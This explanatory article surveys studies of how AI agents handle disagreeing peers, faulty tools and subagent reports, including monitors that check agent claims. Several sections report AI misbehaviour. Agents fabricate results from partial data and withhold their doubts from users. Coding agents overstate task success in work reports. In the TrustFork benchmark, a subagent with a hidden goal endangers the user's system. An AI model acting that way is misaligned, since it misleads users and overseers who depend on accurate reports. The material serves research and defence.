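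Suppose releasing a working repair gains 10 points and releasing a faulty one loses 12. On its own, the orchestrator is 50% confident that the repair works, so it expects to lose a point by releasing it and holds it back. If it defers to the agent's opinion, it releases the repair in cases 1, 2 and 3 and gains 2 points on average, so deferring is better than relying on its own opinion. The orchestrator would do better still if it knew from past results that repairs work only 50% of the time when this agent reports 60% confidence. It would then release only in case 1 and gain 2.5 points on average.

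Total Trust doesn't determine how equals should respond to disagreement. Dorst and colleagues show that it is compatible with an agent sticking entirely to a correct first judgement, with everyone converging on one opinion, and with anything in between.

### A weak model against a strong one, and one against six

Suppose a weak model is right about 60% of repairs, a strong one is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 repairs, they disagree on 42. The weak model is right in 6 of those and the strong one in 36. On Elga's approach, the weak model should be only 14% confident in its own answer once it learns of the disagreement. If each model's confidence matched its record, averaging the two would leave the weak model at 35%, which is too high.

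Being outvoted by six equals is harder to judge. Suppose that on four-option questions, the model and each of its six peers are right 70% of the time and pick each wrong option 10% of the time. The six all choose C, and the model has chosen A. The odds in favour of C depend on how independent the peers are:

| The six peers | Odds that C is right and not A |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 16,807 to 1 |
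| Worth about two independent votes | 7 to 1 |
| Copies of one model that always agree | 1 to 1 |

The middle row is the most realistic for models from different companies if their errors are about as correlated as those of the nine judges in Kohli's study. In that case, a model that has only its first impression to go on should usually give up its answer, even though that answer will sometimes be right.

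This changes if the model has checked its answer. Suppose it ran code, and answers checked this way are right 98% of the time. The odds are then 3 to 1 in its favour against two independent votes, although six truly independent peers would still outweigh it. Elga's rule and Kelly's view lead to much the same decision here, because a developer can measure how often checked answers are right. They differ mainly when an agent feels sure of its reasoning but has no other evidence that it is right.

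### What models do when their peers disagree

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers without their reasons, and then answered again. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models gave up 15.6% of their right answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models gave up 62.9%. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

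Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer letter alone doesn't help solve them. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the split peers already favoured the right answer by three votes to one. The final rates (62.9% and 51.5%) differ by less than the increases (47 and 19 points).

The models' behaviour after a wrong first answer is better evidence of poor judgement. In those cases, when all six peers gave the same different wrong answer, the models switched to it 56.8% of the time, slightly more often than they switched to the right answer when all six peers gave that. These are averages, and the models differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous peers, giving up 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones when they were right. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its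 right answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a larger test, on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched from a right answer to the peers' answer in 22.8% of cases on MMLU's general academic questions, 54.8% on GPQA's difficult science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts.

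The SimpleQA result is less alarming given that the models were right on only 9.4% of those questions when they answered alone. A model whose four peers all disagree with it therefore has good reason to think it is wrong. More accurate models also conformed less on MMLU and GPQA, while model size made no clear difference. Compared with peers that only gave their answer, peers that added a one-line reason raised conformity on MMLU slightly, to 24.9%, and peers that claimed to be certain lowered it to 18.6%.

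Telling a model to resist its peers doesn't fix the problem. Hussain and Nielbo tried five prompts that ask for an immediate answer, including one of their own that asks the model to change its answer only for a reason it can name. On MMLU, the strongest prompt, which asks the model to reflect, preserved 7.9 points' worth of right answers but prevented 15.3 points' worth of useful corrections. The other prompts that helped models keep right answers also made them reject peers who were right.

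Only reasoning through the question first led the models both to keep more of their right answers (by 7.2 points) and to accept more of their peers' corrections (by 9.6 points). This happened only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the models could work out the answer. In subjects that rely on recall, neither figure changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across the datasets, but a person who knew only their written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

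Step-by-step reasoning helped the smaller models in Qu and colleagues' study less. With it, they gave up 36.5% of their right answers when their peers all agreed on a wrong one, down from 63.9%, but they also became less likely to accept a correction. A model that reasons its way to a wrong answer may hold on to it more firmly. Like the code run in the earlier example, reasoning helps an agent judge its peers only if the reasoning is usually right.

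### Quiz peers with a history

In KAIROS, a quiz built by Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, the model also sees how its peers answered earlier questions. The benchmark measures a model's utility *U*, the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after seeing its peers, and its resistance *R*, the share of its right answers that it keeps. If the model alone is right on a share *p* of the questions, seeing the peers changes its accuracy by

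(1 − *p*)*U* − *p*(1 − *R*).

If a model is right 80% of the time, revising its answers after hearing from peers makes it more accurate only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the share of right answers it abandons. Peers that would help a weak model can therefore harm a strong one.

KAIROS defines a peer's "trust level" as how often the peer agreed with the model before, not how often it was right. The models still took this into account. When the peers backed the most tempting wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if the peers had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. Past agreement is some evidence that a peer is competent when the model itself is usually right, but relying on it favours peers that share the model's mistakes.

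Song and colleagues then trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the right answers lowered resistance by about 16 points and raised utility by less than 7. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for reaching right answers, brought resistance back to within a point of its original level and kept the improvement in utility. Even the best trained version did worse with peers than alone, scoring 60.7% rather than 65.6%. It isn't clear how training affected the models' robustness, which Song and colleagues describe in their results section as comparable to that of the untrained models but in their conclusion as reduced.

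### Groups, allies and job titles

Conformity to a wrong majority can be reasonable, because a model doesn't know that researchers wrote the peers' answers. Changing an answer because of a meaningless label is harder to defend. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) took questions from nine tasks and gave 12 open models the ones they had already answered correctly alone. Seven scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when there were no group labels, 16.7% when labels placed the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when labels placed them in another group.

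The groupings were AI or human, the model's own family or GPT models, and Blue or Green. A peer's colour has no bearing on whether it is right, yet the colours produced the largest drop, to 4.2% for peers of the other colour. The drop looks like an improvement only because the majority was always wrong. A model that ignores Green peers because they are Green would probably also ignore them when they are right, although Soffer and colleagues didn't test this.

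They also replaced one of the seven peers with an ally that gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines, one such ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models reacted differently:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
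| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the majority's own group made no significant difference. An ally from the opposite group strengthened whatever effect the majority already had, so when an outsider gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often. This also happened when the outsider was a human and the majority were AIs. If several AI reviewers approve a repair and a human reviewer then objects, the objection could therefore make an orchestrator more likely to accept the repair.

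In Hussain and Nielbo's test, which had no group labels, one correct dissenter did lower conformity on MMLU, from 22.8% to 15.3%. The labels may explain why the two studies' results differ, but the studies also used different models and numbers of peers.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering cut conformity to the unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the group effects, including the harm done by a correct outsider. The main exception was that an ally from the model's own group still helped, lowering conformity to the other group's wrong answer to 3.9%. Developers who turn reasoning off to save money may therefore bring the bias back.

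Labels that sound like qualifications also affected the models' answers. Calling the wrong peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, and saying they lacked this status lowered it to 6.2%. When Qu and colleagues gave one of their split peers a title such as "team leader", the models gave up 20.6% of their right answers, up from 15.6%, and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones.

Qu and colleagues also found that models followed peers with titles more often as the number of those peers rose from one to five. The increase was about 30 percentage points when those peers were right and 28 when they were wrong. The peers without titles always gave the opposite answer, so each extra title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer, and these figures don't isolate the effect of a title. But they do show again that models follow a group almost as readily when it is wrong as when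 it is right.

### When an orchestrator goes by the label

TrustFork, the benchmark from Mao and colleagues, tests orchestrators that can change files through their subagents. In each of its 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator has four subagents. One has a hidden goal that puts the user's system at risk, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator may see each subagent's model name, its tier (top model or cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. These labels are false in some tasks and hidden in others.

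When one subagent gave a risky response and another contradicted it, orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases. That is an average over 16 combinations of orchestrator and software, with rates from 48.0% to 100%, and is not the share of tasks that ended in harm. When orchestrators chose how many subagents to consult, they received no contradicting evidence in 73.2% of tasks. When they had to consult all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

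The labels affected which subagents the orchestrators asked. The orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not account for the whole rise, because the set of models behind them also changed in examples that Mao and colleagues describe.

Hiding the labels from one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three software environments improved 20 of 24 measures, including how often it overlooked a risk and how often it failed to change course after new evidence. However, harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three environments. Certifying the labels as genuine increased that harm in all three. Hiding labels therefore seems to help an orchestrator weigh advice, but the evidence that it prevents harm is weak.

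### When a label is evidence

A label is evidence of competence if senders with it are right more often on this kind of question than senders without it. Suppose large and small models both report a pass for 98% of working repairs, but large models also pass 5% of faulty repairs and small ones pass 20%. A pass from a large model has a likelihood ratio of 19.6, compared with 4.9 for a small model. An orchestrator with no other information should take such a label into account. Once it has a reliable record of a particular subagent's work, the label should add little.

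The label also has to be true. If a tenth of the labels in an equal mix of large and small models are wrong at random, the ratio for a pass labelled "large" falls to about 15. If half are wrong, the label carries no information. A deliberately false label is worse than an uninformative one, because an attacker will put the most trusted label on the least trustworthy subagent.

A certificate can prove which model sent a message, but not that nobody has given that model harmful instructions. The risky subagent in TrustFork, for example, may be exactly the model named on its label. A title such as "team leader" may also be accurate, but it shows who gives orders, not who is likely to be right about a discount code.

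Besides competence, family labels give some indication of independence. In TrustFork, when a subagent from the orchestrator's own family contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still preferred that response in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. Hiding the labels would remove this information too, so the surrounding software should keep the true labels, use them to choose a varied set of reviewers, and show the orchestrator only the reviewers' answers and evidence.

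Soffer and colleagues also recommend that agents commit to answers before seeing any others. It seems to matter whether agents can still see their own answers later. In Ni and Zou's tests, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 89% of questions when its first answer was hidden from it, compared with 8% when the answer was visible. Leaving the answer in view could also make a model keep a wrong answer, so the orchestrator should record its evidence as well. If it thinks the checkout repair is faulty, it can write down which line fails and for what input, and ask the six reviewers what the code does there.

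## Wrong answers from tools, searches and called models

The six reviewers need to know how the payment library treats expired discount codes to say what the code does with one, and most will probably look it up. One wrong search result could then mislead all six and the orchestrator, even if none of them believes anything another agent reports.

### Testimony that looks like data

Search summaries and subagent reports are claims made by the models that wrote them, though they can look like direct measurements because they arrive as tool returns. Even a code executor usually runs a program that a model has just written, so its output can correctly answer the wrong question.

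The pages that a search summary cites may also be written by models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

A detector makes mistakes, and a page written by a model can still be true. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured who wrote the pages, not whether they were accurate. But AI-written pages do make it less reliable to check a page against what the agent already remembers. If a page about expired codes matches the agent's memory, the match looks like confirmation, but it adds almost no evidence if a model wrote the page after learning from the same forum post as the agent.

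### How often agents adopt a tool's errors

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of what agents do with wrong tool results, in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave three tools to 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families and corrupted each tool's output.

The agents used web search to answer 418 factual questions, choosing their own queries. Before an agent saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a fixed wrong answer. In the plausible version, the wrong answer had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. The model also removed the right answer from the results, so an agent could reject the wrong one only by relying on its memory.

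In one test, the agents had to summarise three named documents using a subagent. The subagent returned a five-sentence summary of each, and one summary's main claim was false. For example, it reported that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses convolution instead of attention. In another test, the agents used a code executor to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

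The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer uses the false content, out of the cases in which that content reached the agent. The override rate is the same share for items that the model can answer correctly without the tool, which Yang and colleagues took to mean in at least two of three tries. These are the averages for plausible errors:

| | Search | Subagent | Code executor |
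|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The arithmetic results vary most between models. The four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided but adopted the executor's error on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted it on only 4.7% and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 7.1%, though both adopted far more errors from searches and subagents. A model's record with one tool is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat another.

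The false search results made some models get simple facts wrong. All 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the results. Errors also compounded in tasks that needed both a looked-up fact and a calculation. Six models were right at least 98% of the time when both results were correct, but only 20% to 26% of the time when both were wrong.

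Stronger models did only slightly better. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The four models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible errors and had override rates of 33% to 40%. Ninety questions are too few to rank them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### Why a low adoption rate is no virtue in itself

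Seven models answered four-option questions about long documents they had not seen. A subagent read each document and wrote them a short report. When Yang and colleagues changed the report's decisive sentence to support a wrong option, the models chose that option 94.7% of the time. This was the highest rate in the study, and it is also the easiest to misread. The override rate was 91.9%.

But when the reports were correct, the same models were right 99.2% of the time, compared with 40.3% without a report. An agent that ignored its subagent would have had a very low adoption rate and failed most of the questions. Deferring was the best policy for these agents because they had nothing to check the report against. A developer could give them a way to check it by letting the orchestrator open the document or by having the subagent quote the passage it relied on.

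Search raises the same problem. A model trained on text from when Olaf Scholz was German chancellor should change its answer when a current search result names his successor. In six of the models, correct search results raised accuracy from about 53% to 94%. An agent should usually prefer a fresh search result to its own memory, and a test that counts only the errors it adopts would reward it for ignoring correct results too.

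The override rate partly addresses this problem by counting only questions that the model answered correctly on its own. But the agent can't identify those questions in advance. Suppose its memory is right 53% of the time, its search tool is right 94% of the time, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the search tool about 93% of the time. An agent that has only these two rates to go on should therefore follow the search tool. Doing so will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which the override rate still counts as a failure.

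Accepting an obviously wrong result is better evidence of poor judgement, because the agent could have spotted the error from the result itself. Yang and colleagues also made search results name "11" as the German chancellor, with similar swaps for the other questions. The agents adopted these unrelated answers 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time, although an unfamiliar name might belong to someone who took office recently. In arithmetic, the agents adopted 24.5% of the errors that changed a result by a factor of 2 to 101, though a rough estimate would have exposed most of those errors.

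Tests in which the tool returns correct answers show whether an agent has become too distrustful. When Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the adoption of wrong answers with new instructions or further training, they also measured how often the agents were right when the tool worked. An instruction to distrust every tool would sharply reduce adoption, but it would also lead agents to reject many correct answers.

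### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents often seem to detect that something is wrong. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its output was false. Yang and colleagues also read the reasoning just before the final answer. In runs where the two Qwen reasoning models adopted the executor's error, this reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time.

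The models seldom told the user about their doubts. Across search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%. An orchestrator that reads only a subagent's final message would usually receive the error without a warning.

The prompt may explain some of this, because in the arithmetic task it told the agents to use the executor, and they may have thought this meant reporting its output. Six models adopted false numbers 40.2% of the time when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same numbers came from the user. The two conditions differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that corrects its user may not correct its tools. In the search task, however, the models adopted about as many errors from the user as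 from the tool.

An agent's stated confidence doesn't reliably convey the doubt either. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, a version trained to search the web was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the original model without search. But on questions the model got wrong in every condition, its average confidence in its answers was also higher with search, at 95% compared with 88%.

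Running code had the opposite effect, lowering confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 89% on a set of mathematics problems. That is still much too high for answers that are all wrong. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a program's definite feedback limits confidence, while noisy and ambiguous search results inflate it. Rewarding the models for accurate confidence as well as right answers reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68%.

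### Announced and silent errors

Agents handle a tool failure much better when the tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and made one tool call go wrong in each run. Three faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input) produced an error message. The fourth changed the result without an error message, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

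The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a silent error and 26.8% of runs where the call had worked properly. The last two figures give a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so when one of these agents says a result looks odd, the odds of a silent error only roughly double. Developers can't rely on such remarks to catch silent errors.

Silent errors did little damage to the final state of the files and bookings in these tasks. But Kraishan compared what the agents had changed, not what they told the user, so this result could leave out some harm. An agent that misreads a balance may leave the account untouched and still report the wrong amount.

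In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) show more clearly what agents do with silently damaged data. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and graded the answers from 2,100 runs with planned faults. Of these answers, 45.6% were right and 37.1% were honest failures, such as a report that the data was unavailable. The other 17.3% asserted something wrong or unsupported, which they call fabrication. Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

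The kind of fault mattered more than which model was used. When a file's permissions blocked the agent, it honestly reported failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated a result in 15.3%. When the tool returned only part of the data, fabrication rose to 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the real figure was $48,750.

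"Fabrication" is a harsh word for that, since the agent invented nothing and was wrong only in claiming that its total covered every row. Kaynar and colleagues themselves trace most of the problem to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts damaged data the first time it sees it and builds on it. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

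Researchers kept the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8%, and a message that the data was unavailable in 16.0%. This suggests a simple improvement to tools. A test log that stops after 20 of the checkout's 40 tests looks complete, but if the tool also returned the expected number of tests, the agent could see that 20 were missing.

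Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors than the ordinary versions with all three tools. However, Kraishan found that reasoning models pointed out problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and recovered no more often. That study counted only what an agent wrote after the fault, so models that write less would appear to notice less. On balance, reasoning probably helps an agent catch bad data, but the Qwen traces show that the agent may still pass the data on.

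### When a bad tool is worse than none

Developers usually judge a tool by how much it helps when it works. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, added a comparison in which the tools return no evidence. The agents kept the same prompt, tools and number of steps, and only what the tools returned changed. For questions that need facts from several pages, the score is how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, out of 100. For the other tasks, it is accuracy.

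| Model and task | Correct returns | No evidence | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-page questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, multi-page questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact checking | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, a misleading tool was worse than no evidence. The figures also imply a limit on how often a tool can mislead before it stops being worth using. If each question gets either only correct returns or only misleading ones, Qwen benefits from searching as long as fewer than about 56% of questions get misleading ones. For GPT-4o the limit is about 21%, because it gets more questions right without the tool and so has more correct answers to lose.

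The misleading search results in the table were mostly irrelevant paragraphs, so believing false claims doesn't explain all of this damage. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on them, and seems to have kept searching when it should have stopped and answered from memory. But results that were on topic and wrong also did harm. Qwen scored 9.5 with them, compared with 22.3 with no evidence. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked, its score recovered to 39.1. Persistent errors are therefore much more harmful than a single one, and an agent with a second, independent source has a good chance of recovering.

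A tool can also be a trained model that classifies things. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, had agents sort research papers into 40 subject areas with the help of a graph neural network, which classifies a paper partly by the papers linked to it by citations. When the agent was Qwen2.5-7B, its answers matched the network's in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. Averaged over all papers, agreement rose from 60% with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent to 98% with the 7-billion-parameter one.

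Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more and that this lowers accuracy, but deferring to the network was the better choice on average. Among papers whose neighbours mostly share their subject, an agent that could look up the neighbours' subjects was right 81% of the time, while a separate agent with the network was right 71% of the time. The agent with the network couldn't look up the neighbours, so its alternative to deferring was to rely on the paper's text. Agents that relied on the text were right only 42% of the time on these papers, and they also did worse than the network on every other group.

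The agent's real mistake was to ignore evidence that the network might be wrong. The network could also return a separate score meant to flag unusual papers, on which its label might be unreliable. In 83% of cases, the 7-billion-parameter agent made a single call, read the label and never requested the score. This is much like accepting a subagent's conclusion without reading the attached test log.

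The finding about stronger models covers only one small family of models. Among the much larger models that Yang and colleagues tested, the bigger ones generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. The smallest models may defer less because they use tools badly. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent often gave a different answer from the network, but it was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network.

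### Source labels and repeated claims

A search often returns pages that disagree, so an agent also has to choose between them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters make that choice. The researchers showed each model two tables about the same person, place or organisation that differed in one fact, such as a nationality. They attributed each table to a government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how much the source changed the model's answer. The subjects and sources were all invented, so the models could not rely on memory.

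The models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences are a reasonable default for questions about a person's nationality, but they could be a bad one for questions about a payment library, where an unknown developer's forum post may be more accurate than a newspaper article.

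Models may respond to a source's type but not to its record of accuracy. That would reconcile this result with the earlier finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues that models hardly distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. For example, a model could prefer any newspaper to any social media account and still be unable to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one.

Schuster and colleagues found that simply repeating a claim from a less credible source could also override a model's preference for institutions. A repeated claim adds no evidence if one page has copied another, and copying takes little effort, so anyone who wants agents to believe something can publish it many times. Fine-tuning removed up to 79.2% of the effect of repetition while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

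When Schuster and colleagues let the models decline to answer, most also rarely did, although nothing in the unlabelled tables indicated which was right. Some of the larger models declined more often. Qwen2.5-32B put a 59% probability on declining, while the three OLMo-2 models put 1% or less.

Source labels have little effect on a model's answer when all the search results agree. Yang and colleagues labeled every false search result with a source and told six models to consider the label. The models adopted the false answer 72.2% of the time with a Reuters label and 72.0% with a Reddit label. Every result in a search had the same label and supported the same answer, so the label could only have made a model doubt all the results, not helped it choose between them.

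Stating the reliability directly worked slightly better. Marking every result as low in reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while marking every result as high left it at 74.9%. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none had a clear effect. These agents could read a reliability label and still give it far too little weight, like the models that followed a predictor they knew to be always wrong.

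### Which remedies work

Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions on six models. "Compare" told the agent to check a return against what it already knew, "verify" to make a different follow-up call if something conflicted, and "disclose" to report any conflict to the user. The table gives the change in percentage points when each instruction was added, on the same items. "Accuracy" is measured on correct returns and "adoption" on false ones.

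| Instruction | Search: accuracy | Search: adoption | Subagent: accuracy | Subagent: adoption | Code: accuracy | Code: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −9.8 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.6 |

Whether an instruction is worth adding depends on how often the tool is wrong. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, "compare" would improve an agent's search answers only if more than about 38% of its searches returned false results. Most search tools are presumably wrong less often than that. "Verify" causes almost no loss of accuracy when the tool is right, so it would help even with a fairly good tool.

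Verification can probably do more than this experiment shows. A second search returned the same false answer, and a second call to the subagent returned the same text, so the agents had no independent source. The code executor was different because it altered every number it printed by the same factor. An agent could have discovered the fault by asking it to print the number 1, which may be why extra calls helped most with that tool.

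General advice to be careful helped less. Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed no more silent errors than before. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, mostly in cases where the tool had returned an error. When the tool returned partial data, fabrication stayed at around 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed that rows are missing won't report them, even if it is trying to follow the instruction.

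Retraining the models also gave poor results. The best method Yang and colleagues tried for reducing adoption trained the model on pairs of responses to a false return, favouring the response that resisted it. This lowered adoption in Qwen3-30B by less than 5 points and lowered accuracy with correct returns by 1.7 points. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on successful runs with correct returns raised adoption by 12 points and lowered accuracy by 11.

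The models seem to contain information they don't use. In the arithmetic task, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activity after a tool return. The classifier separated correct returns from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. Altering that activity during the task reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45%, but its accuracy rose only from 23% to 29%, and the other two models gained little or nothing. Developers might do better to use such a classifier to flag false returns than to alter the model's activity.

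Ordinary code can also check an agent's answer. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that tests whether the main figures in an answer appear in any tool output and recalculates totals from the rows the agent received. A stronger language model checks for other mistakes, and the agent can revise a rejected answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the data was partial, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the tool's output exactly.

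Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang and colleagues had agents repeat each query and discard inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, this filter caught nearly all the false results when most results were false, but the answers improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own weak knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, which scored just 2.9 on the multi-page questions when it had no evidence, the filter made the answers worse. An orchestrator that distrusts a page about how a payment library handles expired discount codes has a better alternative, because it can enter an expired code in a test copy of the shop and see what happens.

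## Reports and records passed from agent to agent

Suppose a subagent enters one expired code in the test shop, sees no crash, and reports that the checkout now handles expired codes. The test worked, but the report covers every expired code and every page that accepts one. If the orchestrator copies that sentence into the project's notes, an agent reading them next week will see a general claim with no sign that it rests on one test.

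### What coding agents report about their own work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often such reports are unfaithful in real development work. (A different Yang led the tests of unreliable tools described earlier.) They used SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers of public software projects who had agreed to be recorded. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier commands and their output. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

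"Unfaithful" here means false or unsupported. A claim that goes beyond the agent's records counts as unfaithful even if it is true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood may be below 37%. But some claims remained unresolved, and a few of those were probably false.

To see what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. A claim can belong to more than one category.

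| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported that all changes were in place, but part of the page still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others |
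| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than it does here. Users notice it easily because the program still fails, whereas a wrong explanation can go unchallenged for a long time.

In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment.

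Yang and colleagues also built a detector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares a report with the record of the agent's actions. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which weights performance on faithful and unfaithful claims equally. The same model scored 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 39. The detector needs the full record of actions, so if an orchestrator receives only the final message, the surrounding software would have to run it.

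### True edits, passing tests and a claim that goes too far

The agent in the database case really had edited the code. In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had carried out each of those steps, but it was wrong to conclude that the task was done, because it had uploaded the work to the wrong place.

In a work report, an agent usually states what it did, what a check showed, and what the user now has. It infers the last from the first two. In 110 of the overstated claims, the agent had left out part of the job. In 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle, and in 56 the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would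 start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

An agent can make this mistake without misreporting any test. Suppose that 70% of repairs work, and that the tests pass on 98% of working repairs and 30% of faulty ones. About 88% of the repairs that pass will work, so an agent that writes "fixed" whenever the tests pass will be wrong in about 12% of those reports.

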